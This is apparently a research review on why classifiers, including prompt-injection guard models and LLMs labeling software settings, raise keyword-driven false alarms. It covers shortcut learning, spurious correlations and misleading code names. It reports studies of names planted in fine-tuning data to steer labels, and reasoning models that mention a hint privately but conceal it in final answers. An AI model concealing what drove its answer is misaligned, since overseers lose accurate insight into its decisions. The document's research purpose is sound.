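Granite Guardian's rate rose from 2 in 113 prompts to 12 in 113, which is unlikely to be chance. For each of the other models, the increase was at most four prompts and could easily be chance. Still, all six models that flagged anything flagged more prompts with three suspicious words than with one. This is better evidence than a model's own explanation, because the number of suspicious words varies by design. But the three groups contain different prompts, not the same prompts with words added, so prompts with three suspicious words may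 also be longer or look more like attacks in other ways.

Most of these rates are much lower than those in PIDS-Bench. One reason may be that NotInject is easier. According to Shire and Kim, its creators warned that it might understate the problem for realistic prompts. Another reason is that most of the eight models mainly look for content such as violence and hate speech, so words typical of prompt injections are not the words most likely to mislead them.

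Lek and colleagues' results on PHTest support the second explanation. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23% of them and the largest Qwen3Guard model 20%, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3. The two versions of Granite Guardian flagged 72% and 27%. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, so its perfect result on NotInject does not mean that it never produces false positives because of suspicious words.

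ShieldGemma did well on both sets, flagging 2% to 10% of PHTest depending on the version, but this is probably because it rarely flags anything. On six datasets that also contain harmful material, two of its three versions had an average F1 of about 0.35, while every other guard model scored at least 0.70.

Lek and colleagues also tested a prompt about a fictional person's credit card details from XSTest, a test suite for finding models that reject harmless requests. They showed the prompt to four guard models piece by piece, from left to right, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each piece. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict. Rewriting the prompt to move that phrase could reverse a guard model's decision, even though the request was essentially the same.

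This comes closest to showing that a phrase, rather than the meaning of the request, drives the decision, but it is a single prompt, and the test moved the phrase without replacing it. The piece-by-piece results are also harder to interpret than they seem. A prompt cut off after the request for credit card details, but before it is clear that their owner is fictional, does look suspicious. A sudden jump in the probability at that point may be reasonable if it falls again once the rest of the prompt is included.

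### Which models the tests cover

The newest general-purpose models in these studies are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Later models have surpassed them. The studies by Lek and colleagues and by Shire and Kim tested only guard models and dedicated detectors, most of them small, so their results do not show how a leading general-purpose model would classify the same harmless prompts.

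The results for the 2025 models aren't enough to predict confidently how their successors will do. On the concurrency reports, GPT-5 raised about half as many false alarms as GPT-4o when neither had the example patterns, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. But on the public security logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged almost ten times as many harmless chunks as GPT-5, and the smaller GPT-5 mini did exactly as well as GPT-5. The choice of model can evidently matter more than its size or generation, so anyone using a newer model as a classifier would have to measure its false-positive rate on their own task.

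## When a keyword is evidence and when it is a shortcut

A keyword can be useful evidence for a classifier. Settings with "cache" in their names probably affect performance more often than others, so a person who could see only the names would be right to consider the word. The keyword becomes a shortcut when the classifier gives it more weight than better evidence, such as the code that uses the setting.

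### How much a keyword should count

Suppose half of a system's 1,000 settings are performance-sensitive. A keyword occurs in the names of 40% of the sensitive settings and 10% of the others, so 200 sensitive settings and 50 others have it. A perfect reader who sees only the names should give each of these 250 settings an 80% chance of being sensitive and label them all "yes", and 50 of those labels, or one in five, will be wrong.

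All 50 errors are keyword-driven false positives. Only 300 of the 750 settings without the keyword (40%) are sensitive, so the reader would have answered "no" if the keyword had been missing. But the reader has made no mistake in reasoning, because answering "no" for all 250 settings with the keyword would avoid these 50 errors and cause 200 others.

The reader now looks at the code for one of the 250 settings and finds that it only writes a line to a log. Suppose code like this is 50 times likelier when a setting is not sensitive. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the earlier odds by 1/50:

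odds = (200 / 50) × (1 / 50) = 0.08

probability = 0.08 / (1 + 0.08) ≈ 7%

The multiplication assumes that, among settings with the same label, the name does not help predict the code. The table compares this setting with one that lacks the keyword.

| What the reader sees | Estimate with keyword | Estimate without keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 80% | 40% |
| Name and code | 7% | 1% |

When the classifier can see the code, the keyword should still change its estimate slightly, but the label should be "no" with or without the keyword. A classifier whose estimate stays near 80% is using the keyword as a shortcut, because it answers as if it had not seen the code. The keyword could rightly decide the label if the code were weaker evidence. For example, if the code were only three times as likely for a non-sensitive setting as for a sensitive one, the estimate would be 57% with the keyword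 and 18% without it.

The right weight for a keyword also depends on the base rate. At the 21% base rate that Liang and colleagues measured in widely used systems, the same keyword would justify an estimate of only 52% from the name alone. A classifier that had learned to estimate 80% from that keyword would be overconfident.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were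 smaller.

Testing the network on new pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it has learned, because all three rules give the right answers. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than guessing, so it must have learned position. A test set can have the same problem with keywords. If every setting in it that contains "cache" is sensitive, a classifier that flags the word gets the same score on those settings as one that correctly analyzes the code.

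A shortcut is therefore different from memorization, which fails even on new data of the same kind. Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on what people want the classifier to do. Nothing in the star and moon pictures made shape the correct rule, although most people would choose it. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual training method encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple rule that works.

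BERT, an early language model, provides an example of a shortcut in text. Researchers trained it to pick the right line of argument, but the word "not" alone was enough to do this better than chance. When researchers removed such cues from the data, BERT's performance dropped to chance.

### Three cases from text classification

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To build a dataset called SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It should have done little better than the 34% accuracy of always choosing the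 most common label, but it reached 67%.

The workers' habits revealed the labels. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks." Others wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Even "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. The word "nobody" is an extreme case. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 training examples with this word that were labeled "contradiction" and 13 that were not.

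Models that saw both sentences seem to have used the artifacts too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93% on the examples that the word-counting classifier got right and 73% on the rest. Some of this gap may exist because the second group is harder for other reasons. The model can't have relied on the artifacts alone, since 73% is far above chance.

A surface cue can also involve more than one word. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models accept any conclusion whose words all occur in the first sentence. That rule usually works in MultiNLI, a larger dataset of the same kind, where they counted 2,158 training examples that fit it and 261 that contradict it. They built a test, HANS, in which the rule is wrong half of the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the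 doctors", although both sentences use the same words. All four models they tested, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule was right. When it was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but failed every HANS example in which the subject and object were swapped.

Results on HANS may exaggerate the problem. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared HANS with MultiNLI examples in which most words overlap but the conclusion doesn't follow. BERT was right on 82.5% of the MultiNLI examples and only 12.9% of the corresponding HANS examples. HANS uses sentence structures that are rare in MultiNLI, so a model may fail because it hasn't learned them. But the MultiNLI examples may be too easy. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 MultiNLI examples that contradict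 the word-overlap shortcut had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could get many of them right by using the negation as another shortcut.

The third case is the closest to a keyword-driven false positive. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxic-comment classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

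About 10% of the comments in the test data were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the calculation used for the settings implies that roughly 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic. Someone who saw only that word would have had reason to guess "toxic", but the classifier was given a whole sentence that was plainly harmless. Dixon and colleagues say their models could take context into account, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word to make them do so.

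### What makes a word's link to a label spurious

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that does not come from what defines the label. The link between the word "cat" and the label "contradiction" is an obvious case, but researchers disagree about whether a correlation is spurious when the word is related to the label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021), arguing that no single word should carry information about the label in tasks that require understanding language. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negative or sarcastic one. By this standard, half of the reviews containing "amazing" in a two-label dataset should be positive and half negative.

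Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write or select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model a person who starts with balanced examples but discards a negative one containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1 / (2 − r). If the person discards three out of four, the share is 80%. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't reduce it and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. They measure this with a standard test:

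z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p is the observed share of one label among n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. For the invented keyword, p is 0.8, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 250, so z is 9.5. Gardner and colleagues' cut-off for SNLI's 28,000 words works out at about 5, so their test would flag the keyword even though a perfect reader of names should use it.

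The two conclusions are compatible because they serve different purposes. Gardner and colleagues want to measure whether a machine understands language, and they accept that a word like "amazing" helps if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately. An engineer looking for sensitive settings also wants accurate classification, so using an informative keyword is not a fault in itself.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that a word's statistical link to a label differs from its effect on the label. In his invented restaurant reviews, people tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. If 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" is informative, yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a review is positive. A word can also affect the label without being informative. Suppose pleased reviewers write "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally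 often, and displeased reviewers write "wasn't delicious" and "was disappointing" equally often. Then "delicious" on its own doesn't help predict the label, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of every review that contains it.

Almost every word will have some link to a label, because having none requires an exact balance like this one. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful link takes knowledge of the task as well as statistics. He recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label but don't affect it, because their links to it are likely to change from one set of texts to another.

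Joshi and colleagues make a related distinction between two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word would change an item's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an item with a different label would produce the original label. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", both probabilities are low for the director's name, so a classifier should ignore it. In "The differential will not grow", "not" is necessary for a contradiction with a sentence saying that the differential grows over time, but it isn't sufficient, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. A classifier has to use "not" together with the words around it instead of treating it as sufficient.

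On this account, the letters "gc" in a setting's name work like the director's name. Renaming gc_log_threshold_in_ms would not change what it does, and renaming key_cache_size_in_mb would not make the cache less important. The name is only a clue to what the code does, so the more conclusive the code is, the less the name should count. Words in a bug report are more like "not", because a report without "deadlock" may no longer describe a concurrency bug. But the word isn't enough to establish that there is one, since a report can also mention a deadlock that someone has ruled out.

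This distinction doesn't settle what a classifier should do when it has little besides the keyword. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that people constantly rely on default assumptions in such cases. When someone asks who the US president is, they normally mean the current one, though the answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or a television series. A model without such defaults would be less useful, so the paper opposes removing from the training data every link between a word and a label. It also suggests that a model should say when the context is insufficient or ask for more. If a setting's code is unavailable, for example, the classifier would report the 80% estimate as a guess from the name.

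The disagreement persists partly because researchers have different reasons for objecting to a link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that used a formal causal definition. Researchers usually called a link spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, did not hold for new data, was not one a person would use, or could cause social harm. Which of these objections applies depends on the keyword. "Cache" is relevant to performance, engineers also treat it as a clue, and a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test, so the main worry is that the link may be weaker in another system. With "gay", a false alarm can also make it harder for people to discuss their own lives.

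### What changes with a prompted model

The classifiers in the three cases above had learned from labeled training sets, so researchers could look for the source of an error by counting words. In MultiNLI, for example, "never" raises the odds of contradiction by a factor of 2.86, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish that a model trained on the dataset relies on the word.

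Counting single words can also miss part of the problem. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples so that thousands of words were less strongly associated with one label. Models trained on the reweighted data still did better when a word came with its usual label. One likely reason is that the new weights strengthened the links between word pairs and labels.

A prompted LLM, such as the GPT-3.5 model in PerfSense, has no labeled training set for the task. It presumably learned to associate "gc" with performance during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. That text wasn't labeled for the task, so no one can count how often "gc" occurred with the label.

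In 2022, Joshi and colleagues hoped that prompting with a few examples would avoid the biases of labeled datasets, and Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended moving away from large-scale fine-tuning for similar reasons. They were probably right about annotation artifacts, which come from how people produced a particular dataset. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in sentences written by paid workers but not in text written under more natural conditions. Similarly, a model that has never trained on SNLI's labels is unlikely to associate mentions of cats with contradiction.

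But ordinary text has regularities of its own, such as the association between a surname and a nationality. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied such associations in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, trained small language models on half of them and kept the rest for testing. They controlled how often a surname determined a fact about its bearer. When it did so 90% of the time, most methods for detecting made-up answers no longer worked well, because the models gave wrong answers confidently.

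The study could not directly measure the strength of an association in real models, so it used Wikipedia to check how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same articles. Models such as GPT-5 gave more confident and consistent answers, including wrong ones, when those things appeared together more often. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because things that share many articles often are connected, which partly justifies the confidence. The questions also asked for facts, not class labels. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a keyword error will show up as a low probability.

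The testing method from the older research also works for prompted models. HANS includes items whose cue points to the wrong label, and anyone can test a prompted model the same way, using negatives that contain the cue, because the test needs only inputs and correct answers. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar data is harder. SNLI's own test set is familiar by design to a classifier trained on SNLI, but no one can say which software settings are familiar to an LLM in that sense. If a user fine-tunes the LLM on labeled settings, the situation is again like that of the SNLI classifier. Even a few examples in a prompt can create a link between keyword and label that can be counted, if every "yes" example contains "memory".

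The associations also differ. "Cat" had nothing to do with contradiction, but garbage collection does affect performance, and an LLM that didn't know this would be a worse classifier, so removing the association would be the wrong goal. It matters more how strongly the word pushes the model towards a label and whether the rest of the input can overcome that push. Researchers can partly measure the strength of the push without a training set by showing the model random words from the task's texts. If the model still prefers a label, that preference is called domain-label bias.

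## Why a topical word moves the label

A topical word can come to influence the label during pretraining or fine-tuning. In software, the word is usually part of a name, and a model that reads the code has to weigh the name against what the code does. Researchers have run experiments on each of these situations, but they did not design them to test performance words.

### Associations from pretraining

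*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure domain-label bias. One test used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a dataset of tweets to label "hate" or "neutral", with nearly equal numbers of each. Fei and colleagues replaced the tweet in the prompt with random words drawn from the dataset, using as many words as an average tweet contains. GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 95% and "neutral" 5%. With random English words instead, it favored neither label.

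They define the bias as half the total change in the label probabilities:

bias = ½ × Σ |P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the dataset)|

The sum runs over all labels. If "no preference" means 50% for each label, the bias for the tweets is:

½ × (|0.50 − 0.95| + |0.50 − 0.05|) = 0.45

With two labels and an even starting point, the bias can't exceed 0.5, so this is close to the maximum. Going from 50% to 95% multiplies the odds of "hate" by 19. If the dataset's vocabulary had the same effect on real tweets, a tweet that GPT-J would otherwise give a 5% chance of being hateful would get a 50% chance.

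The preference affected how GPT-J labeled real tweets. It labeled most of them "hate" no matter which examples the prompt contained, and it rarely beat random guessing on datasets with a large bias. Correcting for the preference improved its scores on these datasets by up to 37%.

The bias depends on the labels' names. It disappeared when Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", so it must come from a link between the tweets' vocabulary and the label names. But the original names gave the best results once the researchers had corrected for the bias, so the link also carries useful information, as the link between "cache" and performance does.

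Across the study's 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks, in which the model decides whether a text has some property, such as being hateful or ironic. Finding performance-sensitive settings is also a detection task.

However, random words from hate-speech data still have some meaning. They probably include insults, and a person forced to guess from such a string might also choose "hate". The measurement covers a whole vocabulary, so it can't show which words cause the preference. A preference that applies to every tweet in a dataset is closer to a general tendency to answer "yes" than to a keyword error.

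On three datasets with a large bias, GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters performed about equally badly. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help the largest GPT-3, which averaged 51.5 out of 100 on three sets of tweets with no examples, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen. A version trained to follow instructions did better, scoring 58.5 with eight examples and 64.1 when the prompt also described the task. It still improved when Fei and colleagues corrected for the bias, so instruction training had reduced the problem but not removed it.

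### Tests on newer models

All of those models date from 2022 or earlier. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) describes a similar test on five newer models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, generate text from left to right, like most language models. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer gradually.

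Some of the preferences were extreme. Guo and Yuan gave Qwen3.5 four examples of each label and asked it to label 200 statements "safe" or "unsafe". It called all 200 "unsafe", although half were safe. As in the older study, the label names mattered a great deal. For one set of film reviews, the researchers changed only the two words that stood for "positive" and "negative". With "strong" and "weak", Qwen3.5 gave the positive label 48% of the time and Llama-3 59%. With "kind" and "cruel", the figures were 100% and 99%.

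The vocabulary of the texts seems to have had little to do with the preference for one label. Guo and Yuan examined 86 combinations of model and label names, and in 45 of them one label made up at least 80% of the answers. Subtracting the preference measured on random words drawn from the task's texts restored the balance in 16 of the 45. Subtracting the preference measured on inputs such as "N/A" also restored it in 16. If the topic's vocabulary had been causing the preference, the random words should have worked better.

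This doesn't refute the earlier finding. Most of the label names were for film reviews, where Fei and colleagues had also found little domain-label bias. The prompts contained only examples, with no task description, and the Qwen3.5 version had no instruction training. A classifier like PerfSense works under quite different conditions.

Evidence from a leading model is weaker. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports how often GPT-5.1 chose each label in a natural language inference test for sentence pairs containing a speculative word such as "might" or "probably". The correct labels were evenly split, but GPT-5.1 chose "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) for 39.5% of these pairs and "neutral" for only 25.8%. The shares were almost the same, 39.4% and 25.2%, for another group of pairs, selected because the second sentence was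 shorter. GPT-5.1 probably avoids "neutral" somewhat in both groups, and the speculative words add almost nothing to that tendency.

The best-controlled test of word associations uses factual questions instead of classification. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They used a standard set of word associations to calculate whether each name was closer to words like "longest" or "shortest". They then selected questions so that this association varied independently of three other influences: how well known the items being compared were, which came first in the question and whether the model knew the right numbers.

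Models were roughly 5% to 15% more likely to answer correctly when the association pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one. This effect appeared at every size from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but it was the weakest of the influences. The order of the two names nearly doubled the smallest Qwen3 model's chance of being right, and in the largest models, numerical knowledge raised that chance by about half. Associations therefore still influence newer models' answers, but the effect in this test was small, and the larger models relied more on numerical knowledge.

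### Associations from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a word influence that it did not have before. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, showed this with actors' names, which should not affect whether a film review is positive or negative. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 24,862 reviews. In a few of the positive reviews they inserted the name of one actor, and in a few of the negative reviews the name of another. These made up about 0.3% of the reviews. (The paper once prints 0.03%, but it also gives the number as 72, which is 0.3%.)

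They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name. The table gives the share that GPT-2 classified correctly.

| Reviews | Original name | Name linked to positive reviews | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A name linked to the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. The bottom row shows that GPT-2 wrongly called 30% of the negative reviews positive with their original names and 67% with the name linked to positive reviews. More than half of the false positives in the second case are therefore due to the name. This is much firmer evidence than a transcript that mentions a keyword, because only the name in each review changed.

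A word can affect the label even if it is rare in the training data and doesn't always appear with the same class. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 misclassified all the test reviews in which the name was associated with the wrong class. Even when only 0.1% contained the name, and one in five of its occurrences were in the opposite class, accuracy on such test reviews fell by 4 points. In a training set of 1,000 software settings, 0.3% would be only three settings, though Eshuijs and colleagues did not test whether the proportion or the absolute number matters.

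### How the name becomes a label

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the name's influence inside the model. GPT-2 processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The model predicts the label from the information that has reached the last position by the final layer.

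To find the parts that carry the influence, they used a method called path patching:

1. They ran the model on a positive review containing the name linked to negative reviews and recorded the scores of both labels.
2. They ran it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and saved what each attention head and MLP produced.
3. They ran the first version again but replaced the output of one head or MLP with the saved output. If the label scores changed a lot, that part had been carrying the name's influence.

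Averaged over 200 reviews, a few attention heads in the last layers had by far the largest direct effect. These heads attended more to the planted name than to random names. Eshuijs and colleagues then repeated the procedure and traced the heads' information mainly to the MLPs, especially the first-layer MLP.

They propose that the early MLP adds features to the name, and that the late heads read those features and turn them directly into support for a label. They describe this as the model deciding before it has processed the whole review. The claim about added features relies on earlier research into how MLPs handle names, because path patching locates the influence but does not identify the features.

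Eshuijs and colleagues also tested how much of the effect comes from this circuit (the set of model parts they had identified). On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the name linked to negative reviews. They then left the random name in the text but gave the circuit the values it had produced for the linked name. Accuracy fell to 72.1%, so the circuit reproduced 57% of the full drop. On negative reviews, where the linked name raises accuracy, it reproduced 69% of the gain. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the model, so switching off a few attention heads may not remove all of it.

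The experiment shows that a rare word can override the rest of a text in a fine-tuned classifier. It is unclear how easily this happens in a modern model, because GPT-2 classified only 77% of the original reviews correctly, and a model that understands reviews better has stronger evidence to weigh against the name. The experiment also can't explain PerfSense's errors, because Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune PerfSense on labeled settings.

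### Misleading names in code

Programmers can rename a function or variable throughout a program without changing what the program does, so code is a convenient place to test how much names affect a language model. Le, Pham and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick in *When Names Disappear* (2025).

Removing meaningful names from code made it harder for language models to summarize. On ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptive names, GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87 to 59 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 88 to 77. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized one class as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described line by line how the code updated a grid. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming contests where variable names are often single letters, no model's score changed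 by more than 6 points.

Removing the names may simply have removed necessary information, since code doesn't always reveal its purpose. Predicting a program's output is a stricter test because names don't affect the answer. The table gives the four models' average accuracy, calculated from the paper's results for each.

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
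| Neutral placeholders, such as "var1" | 81% | 83% |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading, such as "compute_max" for a sum | 81% | 87% |
| Strings that look alike | 76% | 76% |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average, but misleading names lowered it by only 3 to 4 points, while strings that look alike lowered it by 9 and 14. If the models had mainly been following the meaning of the names, misleading names should have lowered it the most. Much of the drop more likely comes from mixing up variables. The ClassEval test also used only 37 programs, so differences of a few points there may be due to chance.

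Memorization explains another part of the loss in accuracy. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the models new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the original dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o still gave the old output 13 times when the code had its original names, but only twice when the names were misleading. The familiar names apparently helped it reproduce answers from its training data. Renaming can therefore reduce accuracy by removing that help, even when the new names don't mislead the model.

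Showing that a name misleads a model requires predicting which wrong answer the model will give. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models*. They gave a function the names from an unrelated function and asked four models to choose between descriptions of the two. One was GPT-3.5, which PerfSense also uses. The table gives the share of correct choices.

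| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Names from the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

The last three models were almost always right when the names were neutral placeholders, so the code contained enough information to identify the function. When the names were wrong, these models chose the description that matched the names in 21% to 27% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in almost half. This is the clearest evidence that names can outweigh code that a model can understand.

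The effect doesn't necessarily produce false positives. In another task, Shen and colleagues showed models a function with a single description and asked whether the two matched. Names borrowed from another function mainly made the models miss true matches. GPT-3.5 recognized 57% of true matches with the original names and 15% with the borrowed ones. When the pairs did not match, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "yes" in less than 1% of cases even with borrowed names, while Llama 3 did so in 18%. The incorrect descriptions were chosen at random, so the borrowed names rarely fitted them either. A name would presumably cause a false positive only if it suited the class, as "gc" suits "performance-sensitive".

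Shen and colleagues also tested a case in which a few lines of code settle the answer. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, and changed only that variable's name. When the name was typical of a different type, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 90.2% to 87.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, but rose from 82.6% to 84.9% for GPT-4o-mini. None of these changes was statistically significant. This fits the idea that a name should matter less when the code is more conclusive, but this test also changed only one name, while the others changed many. Either difference could explain the weaker effect.

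The setting gc_log_threshold_in_ms falls between the two experiments. As in the test of variable types, its keyword is only part of one name. But the label is less clear from the code than in that test, because the classifier also has to judge whether the overhead of writing to a log counts as an effect on performance.

Labeling code as vulnerable or safe is closer to this kind of judgment. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming variables made models less accurate at this task. Lower accuracy could mean more false alarms, more missed vulnerabilities, or both.

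### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Working through the code before answering might lead a model to give a keyword less weight, but it did not prevent the errors in PerfSense or in Shao and colleagues' test with bug reports. Renaming still lowered accuracy when Le, Pham and colleagues told their models to trace each program step by step.

To measure the benefit of reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues tested the same three Qwen3 models with and without it. Reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the models' answers agreed more often with the numbers they gave when asked for each value separately. The models evidently used their knowledge better, though their answers still contradicted it in many cases. In the sample of reasoning that the researchers read, the models often appeared to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

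Misleading names can also affect reasoning models. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked seven small models to predict the output of short programs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, got 63.8% right with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. For SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Meaningless names barely changed either model's accuracy, but misleading names lowered it by more than 10 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with 50 computer science students on the same tasks, misleading names lowered accuracy only from 40% to 38%.

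The three models without special training in reasoning scored only 9% to 16% with the original names, so they had little accuracy to lose. The comparison therefore does not show that reasoning makes models more vulnerable. The two reasoning models are also far smaller than the models in *When Names Disappear*, where misleading names did less harm. The smaller effect there fits the finding that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, although the programs and prompts also differed.

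Longer reasoning can make things worse. *CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) tested 17 models on code containing misleading text, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. The misleading text lowered accuracy by more than 11 points overall. Reasoning models wrote two to three times as much when the code had been altered, and they sometimes failed completely. One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens.

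A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to which cue influenced its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), a black square marked the correct answers in the prompt's examples. When a square on a new question led models to switch their answers, three reasoning models mentioned it 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best non-reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for some newer models, but only in their private reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers.

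*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that when the prompt contains a cue, most of a model's reasoning steps have no effect on the answer. All three studies used hints that point directly to an answer, which are easier to notice and mention than a topical word. If models often leave even those hints out of their explanations, a classifier's explanation that doesn't mention "gc" is weak evidence that "gc" had no influence.

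### How far training on natural text explains the errors

Wang and colleagues attributed PerfSense's keyword errors to language models learning from natural-language text. Such a model almost certainly connects "gc" with performance. The experiments with random words and with comparisons of rivers support the further claim that an association can push a model towards an answer regardless of what the rest of the input means. But the effect was large only in models from 2022 or earlier and is small in newer ones.

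For these errors to occur, the association must also outweigh the evidence in the code. Shen and colleagues showed that this can happen with GPT-3.5 when all the names in a function are misleading. They found no clear effect on the same model when one name was misleading and the code settled the answer. Neither result shows how often two letters in a setting's name would be enough to outweigh the code.

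None of these researchers varied a model's pretraining data, so it is only an inference that the association comes from natural-language text. Eshuijs and colleagues did control the source of an association, but they introduced it in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 also learned from code, where "gc" may well appear near settings that affect performance, so the association could come from code instead. For someone using the classifier, the source matters less than how strongly the word affects the label.

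Fei and colleagues' method could provide a first estimate of how performance words affect the label. A researcher could give a model random words from Cassandra's documentation, with and without "gc", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "sensitive". If the probability were high in both cases, the model would generally prefer that label in this subject area. If it rose only when "gc" was present, the word itself would be making the model favour the label. A test with real settings would still be needed to show whether the code can outweigh the word's effect.

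## Testing whether the keyword causes the error

The most direct way to test whether a keyword causes an error is to change the keyword, leave everything else the same and see whether the label changes. Two inputs that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair, and the flip rate is the share of such pairs on which the classifier changes its label. This method works even with a commercial model that returns only a label. But the results are easy to misread, because labels sometimes change for unrelated reasons and a keyword may carry information that the classifier should use.

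### Choosing the definition, the words and the settings

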